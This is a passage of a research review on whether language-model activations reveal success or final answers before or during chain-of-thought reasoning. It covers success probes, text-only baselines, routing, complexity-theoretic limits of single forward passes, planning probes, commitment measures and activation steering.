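In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's internal state before its first token predicts whether its chain of thought will reach the right answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of maths problems: algebra questions (AQuA), olympiad problems and Chinese school exercises (cn-k12). For each model and dataset, they collected 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, half of which the model had solved, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their probe is a small neural network with three hidden layers. The text-only baseline trains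 the same kind of classifier on the output of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018.

| Problems | Llama: probe | Llama: BERT | Mistral: probe | Mistral: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 60.0% | 53.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| cn-k12 | 69.1% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe is more accurate than BERT in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. The smallest margins are weak evidence, because an accuracy measured on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points. BERT is also a modest baseline, and a stronger text model might come closer to the probe's accuracy.

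Afzal and colleagues repeated the test while the model was writing. For Llama on olympiad problems, the probe's accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the last. They suggest that the model encodes key information early. The probe may instead mostly detect the problem's difficulty, which doesn't change as the model writes. But on AQuA, the probe's accuracy for Llama rose from 60.0% before the first token to 69.4% after the last.

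David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed the model's internal states slightly later, after the first few tokens of reasoning. He gave Qwen3-8B 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems with difficulty labels. After four tokens, a linear probe predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.84. Baselines using the length of the text and the model's uncertainty about its next token never exceeded 0.59.

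The model can do little mathematics in four tokens, so most of this signal probably comes from the question. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only a problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Within the groups, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones. The probe does distinguish between problems of similar difficulty, but much less well than the figure of 0.84 suggests.

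### Difficulty for students and for models

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, separated difficulty for humans from difficulty for the model on the same problems. They used questions from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), each with a difficulty score calculated from secondary-school students' results. They measured difficulty for the model by sampling several answers to each question and taking the share that were right. They trained a separate probe to predict each measure and evaluated the probes by rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

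They also trained two text-only baselines. One uses only the number of words in the question. The other, TF-IDF, uses how often each word appears and gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. The ranges cover two Qwen maths models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at three reasoning settings.

| Target | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for students | 0.83–0.87 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.15 |
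| Model's own success rate | 0.40–0.64 | 0.25–0.47 | 0.19–0.30 |

The probes predict how hard students find a question much better than they predict whether the model will answer it correctly. A predictor that uses only word frequencies comes fairly close to the probes on student difficulty, so much of that information is in the words of the question.

Some of the gap between the two rows probably comes from the labels. The student scores are based on large numbers of test-takers, while GPT-OSS-20B's success rate is based on five answers per question and can take only six values. At its high reasoning setting, the model solves 84% of the AMC problems, which leaves many tied at the top. As the model's reasoning setting rises from low to high, the probe's correlation with its success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40, and the word-frequency baseline's correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.25. Both would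 be expected to fall if the success rates had become harder for any predictor to rank.

At every reasoning setting, the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's results predicted the model's failures better than the students' actual difficulty scores did. So the activations contain some information about difficulty that is more relevant to language models than to people.

### Longer reasoning and weaker forecasts

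Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that success becomes harder to predict as GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer. From the low to the high reasoning setting, the linear probe's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.64, while the model's accuracy rises from 86.6% to 92.0%. The accuracies are for MATH alone, but the AUROCs are averages over three datasets. In each case, the model answers each question five times and the most common answer is scored.

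| Test questions | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Average of the three | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| AMC (outside the average) | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

On MATH, where the rise in accuracy comes from, the probe doesn't get worse. Its score falls most on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. The model solved 28 of them at the high setting, so the probe's score of 0.375 depends on how it rated two failures. A neural-network probe averages 0.76 and seems to recover most of the lost signal because of the same two questions. It scores 0.858 on AIME but does worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K.

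The decline on AMC is more convincing because the test set has 2,975 questions. Longer reasoning seems to weaken the forecast on some problems. This may be because more of the outcome then depends on what happens during the reasoning, which the state at the end of the prompt can't reflect.

### Self-assessment or apparent difficulty

Before the first output token, the activations depend only on the prompt and the weights. Two attempts at the same question start from the same state, so a probe at this point can distinguish between questions but cannot predict which attempts at a given question will succeed. The probe may rely on something particular to this model, such as whether the model can recall a certain fact, which would be self-assessment, at least in a weak sense. Or it may rely on features of the question that any competent reader could see.

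Text-only baselines test the second possibility, and they do well. On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a baseline that uses word frequencies has an AUROC of 0.86 for one Qwen coding model and 0.84 for a larger one, compared with 0.91 and 0.90 for the probes. For a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the baseline scores slightly higher than the probe, at 0.83 compared with 0.81. On MATH, text-only baselines score 0.77 to 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B, so their advantage over guessing is about four fifths of the probe's. Word frequencies capture only part of what a question says, so a better text-only predictor might score higher.

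Kirin's study shows how much a better baseline can change the conclusion. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. In the original version, from July 2026, Kirin read the activations just before the model's final-answer line and called the result "strictly pre-answer". A later check found that 56% of the responses in one set had already stated the correct conclusion by then. In the November version, Kirin read the activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded any response that had already given an answer.

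On about 600 logic puzzles, this probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its own tokens gave 0.515. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and used a baseline that included simple facts about each one, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. This baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683, while combining them gave 0.734. Adding the model's state at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, to the facts about the puzzle raised the score by only 0.026. Both improvements were too uncertain to rule out zero.

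Comparing two attempts at the same puzzle controls for difficulty. In 73 pairs where one attempt was right and the other wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. The difference in scores must come from the 48 written tokens, since everything before them is identical. A word-frequency classifier given the same tokens reached 75%.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested self-assessment more directly by using one model's activations to predict another model's success. They gave the same questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, then trained probes on, for example, Llama's activations to predict whether Qwen would be right. If Qwen's activations held private information about its own chances, a probe trained on them should predict its success better than one trained on Llama's. On the full test sets, probes trained on another model's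 activations did as well as those trained on the model's own. This held for all three models on mathematics and for two of the three on factual questions.

But those models are both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so Llama's information about its own success could stand in for information about Qwen's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes using the model's own activations now predicted better than probes using another model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, at 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC in a version of the test that added a larger outside model. It may also be somewhat inflated, because on these questions any information an outside model has about its own success favors the wrong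 prediction.

On mathematics, the advantage did not appear at any depth, and on one dataset the outside models were usually better. The difference from factual questions makes sense because whether a model knows a singer's birthplace depends on what it retained from training, while the difficulty of a maths problem lies mostly in the problem. This also fits the AMC results. Models may share difficulties that students don't have, in which case a probe would predict correctness better than student scores do without using information specific to one model.

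### Checking the probe itself

A probe can also score highly by learning the task itself, using the activations for little more than identifying the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on from the activations of an older language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

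A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The difference, called "selectivity", was 26 points. A neural-network probe was 97.3% accurate on the real task but also 92.8% on the control, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence that the activations represent grammar. By this standard, a linear success probe is easier to interpret than the neural network that Afzal and colleagues used.

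*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this design, arguing that real language doesn't work like the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

Success probes need a different control, because each question normally appears only once and memorising its label doesn't help with new questions. A probe may instead recognise a category of question and learn how often the model fails on it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a chain of thought will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could simply learn the effect of position. One control gives all states at the same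 position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other information about which states succeed. The real probes beat the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

Researchers could run the same test on a success probe, using topics instead of positions. Passing would show that the probe does more than recognise topics, but it might still be detecting general difficulty. A control for memorisation can't rule this out, because the activations do contain information about difficulty.

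### Routing questions to cheaper models

For some uses, it doesn't matter which of these explanations is right. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to decide which of several models should answer each question. Every candidate model reads the prompt once, and its probe estimates the chance $\hat{p}_i(x)$ that it will succeed. The router then picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i(x) - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

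where $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's average cost, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Take $\lambda = 0.1$, a cheap model with cost 0 and an expensive one with cost 1. If their chances on an easy question are 0.95 and 0.97, the values are 0.95 and 0.87, and the cheap model gets it. On a hard question with chances of 0.30 and 0.70, the expensive model wins by 0.60 to 0.30.

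The pool consisted of two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at its three reasoning settings. These are the results on the 5,000 test questions from MATH:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| Random choice | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.44 |

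The router matches the accuracy of the most expensive option at 69% lower cost, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 70%. However, using the medium setting for every question, which requires no probe, costs slightly less than the router and loses only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy. On AIME 2025, the router matched the best accuracy at about a third less cost, but the test had only 30 questions. On GSM8K, it did no better than always using the cheaper Qwen maths model.

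A probe can help with routing without detecting the computation that produces the answer, because routing needs only a score that ranks questions usefully. If a model often fails at geometry and the probe has merely learned to recognise geometry questions, sending those questions to a stronger model still saves money. For the same reason, a good text-only predictor might work just as well, but Lugoloobi and colleagues don't report a router based on word frequencies.

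The savings depend on new questions resembling the ones used for training. For GPT-OSS-20B at its low reasoning setting, a probe trained on MATH has an AUROC of 0.845 on other MATH problems, while one trained on GSM8K has an AUROC of only 0.662 on MATH problems.

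## How early the answer itself can be read

A router needs only a rough idea of whether a model will succeed. Reading the answer itself from the activations is harder, because the model must already have computed it. If a question takes many steps that each depend on the one before, the model may run out of layers before it reaches the answer, and then even a perfect probe could not find it. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources they require, gives a fairly exact account of when this should happen.

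### The longest chain of steps in one forward pass

A prompt might describe a shell game with five cups, giving the pea's starting cup and a series of swaps, and ask which cup the pea ends up under. The obvious method is to follow the pea one swap at a time. Each layer can build only on what earlier layers have produced, so a 32-layer model that handles one swap per layer can follow 32 swaps in a forward pass. A longer list adds positions that the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

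Writing out the steps removes this limit. If the model writes "after ten swaps, cup 3", the next forward pass takes those tokens as input and has all 32 layers to continue from cup 3. A model that writes 100 tokens can carry out about 100 times as many dependent steps as a model that answers immediately.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) turned this intuition into theorems about transformers, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. They start from an earlier result that a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed depth, however long the input. The number of gates may grow with the input length n, but only polynomially (like n² or n³, not 2ⁿ). The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, which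 outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines why the limit holds. A small circuit can reproduce each part of a layer, using majority gates to compute attention's averages. The depth of the stacked circuits depends only on the number of layers, which doesn't change with the input.

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how the limit moves as the model writes more:

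| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which need very little working memory |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton can solve, and possibly more |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which ordinary computers solve in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input one symbol at a time. The shell game is an example, with one state for each cup. The abilities in the last two rows require a transformer with small changes to its normalisation and attention. In the second row, log n is only about ten tokens for a 1,000-token prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no problem that so few steps would help solve.

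Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer of fixed depth can use T written steps to solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can solve. Intuitively, each token can record the output of one gate for later tokens to use. In experiments on tasks that included composing permutations, or working out the final order of items after a series of rearrangements, written steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

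The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they don't give the length at which a particular model will fail. A faster way to play the shell game is to combine each pair of neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, then keep combining neighbouring rearrangements in the same way. This turns 128 swaps into 64 rearrangements, then 32, and into a single one after seven rounds. A 32-layer model could in principle fit in many more rounds than that, if training had found this method. The number of rounds still grows with the list, so a long enough list would need more rounds than any fixed number of layers could fit.

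### The assumption behind the limit

Researchers have proved that transformers without written steps stay within TC⁰, but not that the shell game lies outside it. The claim that it does assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper in proportion to log n, as the rounds of pairing do. Almost all complexity theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as still open whether TC⁰ differs even from P, which is believed to be far larger.

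Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have resolved two other conjectures in complexity theory. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that in October they refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which said that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. In November, both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. The same blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) reports that P versus NP was still open on 3 December. Neither result settles whether TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, so that is still an assumption.

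It is still an assumption, and the exponential time hypothesis also had wide support. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, then raised it to 96% after the November proof.

### Parity, a possible but difficult case

Many experiments on this question use parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of 2s. An automaton with two states can solve it by switching between "even" and "odd" at every 2. Parity lies inside TC⁰, even though it looks like a smaller version of the shell game.

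A circuit can determine whether a string of digits has an odd number of 2s without going through the digits in order. For each number k, a majority gate with some extra constant inputs checks whether the string has at least k 2s. In a four-digit string, the count is odd if it is at least 1 but not at least 2, or at least 3 but not at least 4. A longer string needs more of these gates but no more depth. Without majority gates, the class TC⁰ shrinks to AC⁰, which doesn't contain parity, according to the encyclopedia article *TC (complexity)*.

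The limit also depends on the precision of the model's numbers. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer that writes no steps and stores each number in a constant number of bits can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it cannot compute parity for long enough strings. Parity is within the limit only if the precision can grow slowly with the length of the input. Real models have a fixed precision and a maximum input length, so neither result applies to them exactly.

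Training may not find a solution even where one exists, so a model's failure at parity without written steps doesn't mean its architecture can't do the task. An attention head can average over the string to get the share of digits that are 2s. In a string of 41 digits, having 17 that are 2s gives a share of 0.415, and having 18 gives 0.439. These need opposite answers, so the next layers would have to compute a function whose output flips 41 times as the share rises from 0 to 1. Hahn and Rofin (2024) studied why transformers have trouble with functions this sensitive to a single input.

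The theory applies to probes too, since a probe adds only a layer or two and leaves the combined network at a fixed depth. If the assumption holds, no model and probe together can give the right answer to every shell game once the lists are long enough. For questions that take few dependent steps, the answer may be readable before the model writes anything. The theory doesn't guarantee this, though, because a model that is about to write out its reasoning may not compute the answer in advance.

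### What Qwen3 can answer immediately

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this on 12 tasks. Three of them require long chains of explicit steps. In Parity, the model counts how often a digit appears in a string of 5 to 100 digits. In Cycle, it reads a shuffled list of up to 100 arrows between points and determines whether a path connects two of them. In Subsum, it finds the last digit of the largest sum it can make from a list of numbers without using two neighbours. The other nine tasks cover mathematics, logic, and knowledge or reading.

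Before training any probes, they measured how well the models do with their reasoning mode on and off. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters:

| Task | Guessing | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| Subsum | 10% | 8.4% | 94.7% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 20% | 49.0% | 97.9% |
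| MATH (competition problems) | 20% | 39.3% | 97.7% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 20% | 33.3% | 76.7% |
| MuSR (deduction from stories) | 20% | 55.8% | 65.5% |
| Zebra (logic grids) | 16.7% | 50.6% | 90.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 25% | 92.6% | 97.3% |
| GPQA (expert science) | 20% | 42.6% | 63.8% |

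The mathematics scores are for multiple-choice versions of the datasets, with incorrect answer options written by GPT-4.1, so they aren't comparable with the usual scores.

These results fit the theory. Without written reasoning, the model does no better than guessing on the three serial tasks, but it answers most knowledge and reading questions correctly. Size helps with only some tasks. Qwen3-8B scores 28.0% on GSM8K without written reasoning, 21 points below the larger model, but both models score 45.4% on Cycle, and Qwen3-8B scores slightly higher on Parity.

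A lack of layers may not explain all of the low scores. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B gets 0.6% on Subsum and 3.3% on AIME, far below what guessing would give. The model probably often failed to give a valid answer, in which case these scores are weak evidence of what one forward pass can compute. The Qwen3 models also date from 2025, and OpenAI's finding that better base models reason better without written steps suggests that newer models would score higher, at least on the mathematics.

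### Reading the answer while the model reasons

The probing method, which Xu and colleagues call Tele-Lens, turns an activation vector into a prediction about text that the model hasn't written yet. For a vector $H$ from one layer, it computes

$$\tilde{H} = \mathrm{GeLU}\big((H + E_{\delta})\,A\big)\,B, \qquad P = \mathrm{softmax}(\tilde{H}L)$$

In Qwen3-32B, $H$ contains 5,120 numbers. The matrix $A$ compresses them to 256, the nonlinear function GeLU transforms those, and $B$ expands the result back to 5,120. $L$ is the model's own output table, unchanged, so $P$ gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The vector $E_{\delta}$ specifies which of the next eight tokens to predict, and the probe for the final answer omits it. A third kind of probe predicts the length of the reasoning and replaces $L$ with a layer that outputs a number.

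Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each kind of prediction, using up to 4,000 problems per task. An answer probe is correct if it predicts the answer the model goes on to give, even if that answer is wrong. Besides Qwen3-32B, they used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained on the same tasks. This smaller model writes about an eighth as much text and reasons in a more regular way, so they expected it to show the most planning.

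They take their first reading at the first token of written reasoning, slightly after the pre-generation state. This shouldn't make much difference, because the first token is usually a stock opening such as "Okay", and a few extra tokens add almost nothing to what a transformer can compute.

On all three serial tasks, the first readings were close to chance. For Parity, Xu and colleagues also took a reading each time the model counted another digit. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the eventual answer an average probability of 0.51 for both models. After the last digit, it was 0.97 for the smaller model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. On Cycle, the probability stayed flat until the model had traced a complete path or loop.

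On Parity, the probe is still guessing just before the model reaches the last digit, as it was at the start. The answer would take a long calculation at the start, but a lack of layers can't explain the later failure. By then, the model has usually written down a running count and can use attention to read the one remaining digit from the prompt, so only one small step is left. The running count alone is a poor guide to the answer, because the last digit is often the one being counted, and counting it would change the answer. In the two strings that Xu and colleagues print in full, the counted digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14. The model seems to take the last digit into account only when it gets there.

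On knowledge questions, the answer is partly readable from the first few tokens, most clearly on CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Xu and colleagues shuffled the options, so the probe's accuracy can't come from the right answer appearing more often in one position. However, on almost every task the early readings are less accurate than the answers the same model gives with its reasoning mode off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a vague "gist" and that the models have a "myopic horizon".

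The comparison with direct answers allows another explanation. When the model has to answer immediately, it uses all its layers to produce an answer token, whereas at the start of written reasoning it uses them to produce "Okay". The direct answers show that one forward pass is often enough for a knowledge question, but the model may not do that computation if it isn't about to answer. The probe also reads only one layer at one position, so it would miss an answer stored elsewhere. The results are good evidence that no precise answer is available where Xu and colleagues looked, and weaker evidence that the model has no plan at all.

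### Forecasting the next words and the length of the reasoning

A model could have a plan for finding an answer before it has the answer, so Xu and colleagues tested whether the probes could predict later words of the reasoning. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's five most likely tokens. For the smaller model, the probes were correct more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then fell with distance. It fell less on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern, such as one line for each digit. A probe can predict the form of the next line in such a pattern without predicting the result it will contain.

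The probes for total length had similar limits. Early activations predicted length well on Parity and Subsum, but the number of written steps in those tasks grows with the length of the list of numbers, which is visible in the prompt. The probes did poorly on most other tasks, including Cycle, where the reasoning is as long as the path between the two points and its length can't be inferred from the number of arrows.

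Earlier studies had reported more planning. Xu and colleagues cite *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (Sheng et al., 2025) for the finding that models largely plan their reasoning before generation begins. They also cite *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong et al., 2025), which found that early activations predict features of the coming response, including its reasoning steps.

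The results on Cycle suggest testing any claim of this kind on questions of similar length and difficulty. On average, Qwen3-32B writes about 1,700 characters for a GSM8K problem and 39,000 for an AIME problem. On a mixture of the two, a probe that detected only which dataset a question came from would predict length very well, and so would a text-only baseline. A length probe is evidence of planning only if it passes this test. Even then, it may be detecting how hard the question is for the model, as the success probes do, without any information about the steps to come.

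### Skipping the reasoning when an answer is already readable

An early signal can be useful even if it's vague. Xu and colleagues used it to decide when a model could skip its written reasoning. The model writes five tokens, and the probe assigns a probability $p_i$ to each of the 20 answer tokens used across the tasks. They then calculate how spread out these probabilities are:

$$\bar{H} = \frac{-\sum_{i=1}^{20} p_i \log p_i}{\log 20}$$

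The result is 0 if one answer has all the probability and 1 if all 20 are equally likely. If the result falls below 0.1 at any of the five tokens, the model stops reasoning and answers directly. For example, if the probe gives one answer 95% and another 5%, the result is 0.07 and the model stops reasoning. If the split is 80% and 20%, the result is 0.17 and the model continues.

With this rule, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and 12.4% of MMLU questions. It never did so on Parity, Cycle, Subsum or any of the mathematics tasks. The paper's introduction reports the 16.2% alongside an accuracy loss of only 0.03 percentage points, but that loss is an average over all 12 tasks, and on most of them the model rarely or never skipped its reasoning. On average, it skipped its reasoning on 2.8% of questions.

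The probe still chose which questions to skip better than random selection would have. Accuracy fell by 0.03 points, or roughly one extra wrong answer for every 100 skipped questions. Based on the skipping rates and the accuracies in the table above, skipping the same number of questions at random would have lowered accuracy by about 0.23 points on average. For the smaller model, the rule skipped 13.3% of questions and accuracy fell by 0.47 points.

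The method works only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and Xu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. They don't compare it with simpler rules, such as having the model answer directly and checking the probability of its answer token. The saving also comes from the questions where written reasoning helps least.

### When a preference stops changing

A trained probe may find a pattern that the model itself doesn't use to choose its answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, avoid this by using the model's own output probabilities. They stop the model partway through its reasoning and calculate how likely it would be to continue with "Verdict: yes" and with "Verdict: no". The difference between the log probabilities is

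$$\delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

where "yes" and "no" stand for the complete continuations. A positive δ favours yes and a negative one favours no. If these were the only two options, a δ of 2 would give "yes" a probability of 0.88.

Under their definition, the model commits at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer, δ is at least 2 in absolute value, and the favoured answer doesn't change again before the model writes it. Suppose δ is 3, −1, 1, 2.5 and 4 over five tokens and the model then writes "yes". It commits at the fourth token. The first token doesn't count because the favoured answer changes after it. The "lead" is the number of tokens between commitment and the written answer.

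Simply letting the model continue from each point wouldn't work as a test, because Zhang and colleagues always take the most likely token. Every continuation would repeat the original text and reach the same answer.

They asked Qwen3-4B either whether the sum of four given numbers is even or whether a + b is greater than c + d. The model fills in a template with the intermediate sums before it answers. The stricter run in the table used templates designed to make the answer easier to detect automatically. The last column shows results for a simple rule that predicts the answer as soon as the absolute value of δ reaches 2 and the last three available signs of δ agree.

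| Question and format | Tokens before the answer | Mean lead | Mean lead, stricter run | Accuracy of the early rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even sum, standard | 43 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 52% |
| Even sum, reworded | 54 | 19.7 | 4.7 | 52% |
| Even sum, "affirmative" or "negative" | 41 | 17.2 | 4.2 | 51% |
| Comparison of two sums | 37 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 95% |

The average leads of 17 to 20 tokens on the even-sum questions are less impressive than they look, because the model effectively writes the answer before the lead ends. In the standard template, the line before the verdict is "parity = even or odd", but the lead is counted until the model writes "yes" or "no". A few long leads also raise the averages, and the medians are only 9 or 10 tokens. In the stricter run, the lead is about as long as the text needed to start the verdict line.

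The last column is more informative about the model's state before any reasoning. On every kind of question, the early rule stops within about one token on average. On the even-sum questions, δ is therefore already large when the model has written almost nothing, but its sign predicts the final answer no better than chance, so this strong preference is only a default. On the comparison questions, the sign at the same point predicts the final answer 95% of the time.

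Xu and colleagues found the same division, which appears here within one model and in almost the same format. A rough estimate is usually enough to tell which of two sums is larger, and one forward pass can provide that. Judging whether a sum is even takes more precision, because an error of one in any number changes the answer. But adding four numbers is well within what a transformer can do in one pass, so the difference between the two tasks must come from what the model has learned to do.

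The comparison questions also show that δ tracks the answer the model will give, not the correct one. The model got 10 of the 64 wrong, and in 8 of those it had committed to its wrong answer in advance, by an average of 19 tokens. It committed earlier when it was right, by an average of 33 tokens.

The early values of δ are a weakness of the measure because they compare two very unlikely continuations, since the model is about to write its first sum rather than a verdict. Zhang and colleagues accept that δ depends on the exact wording of the possible answers and don't treat it as a belief. In the stricter run, they compared the full verdict lines with the bare words "yes" and "no". The two versions favoured the same answer at 89% to 100% of positions, depending on the format.

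A linear probe can read δ from the model's activations, with a correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 when its training and test questions share a format. The correlation is only 0.44 when a probe trained on the other formats is tested on the reworded questions. Zhang and colleagues also tried steering the activations along directions that predict δ. Their strongest setting moved δ by an average of 0.12 in the intended direction, compared with its typical size of 2.58, and none of the model's final answers changed.

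## Changing the early signal to see whether the answer follows

Zhang and colleagues' steering changed no final answers, but their edits were weak. Two studies from 2026 used far stronger edits and changed many answers. Both groups concluded that models often settle on an answer or action before they write their reasoning.

A probe alone can't establish that the early signal drives the answer, because a model might lean towards "yes" at the start and then reach "yes" by working through the question properly in writing. If the signal does drive the answer, reversing the signal should reverse the answer.

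### Adding the difference between two averages

Both studies steer with the difference between two averages of the residual stream at the last prompt token. One average covers questions that the model eventually answered "yes", the other those it answered "no". For activations $x$ in a new run:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha w$$

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no".

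Suppose the vectors have two entries, the "yes" average is (4, 1) and the "no" average is (2, 2). Then $w$ is (2, −1). Suppose also that the later layers produce "yes" whenever the first entry exceeds the second by more than 2. A question with the vector (2.5, 2) gets a "no", since the difference is 0.5. With α = 1, the vector becomes (4.5, 1), the difference is 3.5, and the answer changes to "yes".

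This test needs a control, because any large enough change to the internal state might change the answer. Adding the vector (1, 2), which is as long as $w$ and perpendicular to it, gives (3.5, 4), and the answer is still "no".

At α = 1, the edit moves the average "no" question exactly to the average "yes" question. At α = 12, it would move (2.5, 2) in the example to (26.5, −10), far from both averages.

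### Early answers to yes-or-no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used four kinds of question:

- **Anachronisms:** does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- **Logical deduction:** does a statement follow from a few facts about, say, the order of three books on a shelf?
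- **Social chemistry:** is an action, such as "keeping things clean", appropriate?
- **Sports:** is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?

Each prompt contains four worked examples and ends with "Let's think step by step:". The probe takes the residual stream vector at that final colon and scores the question by the cosine between this vector and $w$, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. Cox and colleagues used 500 questions per task to compute the averages and another 500 to test the probe. They also shuffled which option, A or B, meant "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

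They ran two further tests on the written reasoning, using 50 correctly answered questions for each model and task. In one, they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model go straight to its answer. In the other, GPT-5 edited the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The AUROC column in the table below gives the range over the five models, and the other columns give averages.

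| Task | AUROC of the early probe | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers changed by the ellipsis | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 78% | 80% | 7% | 68% |
| Social chemistry | 0.99–1.00 | 86% | 86% | 1% | 18% |
| Sports | 0.81–0.96 | 72% | 82% | 24% | 36% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 69% | 78% | 6% | 32% |

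The probe predicts the model's own answer, right or wrong, and is almost perfect on two tasks. It does worst on logical deduction, where writing helps most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while they write. That is plausible, but writing helps almost as much on sports (9.4 points on average, compared with 9.7 on logical deduction), where the early probe does much better. Gemma 2 2B also gains nothing from writing on logical deduction, yet its early probe has the lowest AUROC of all, 0.69.

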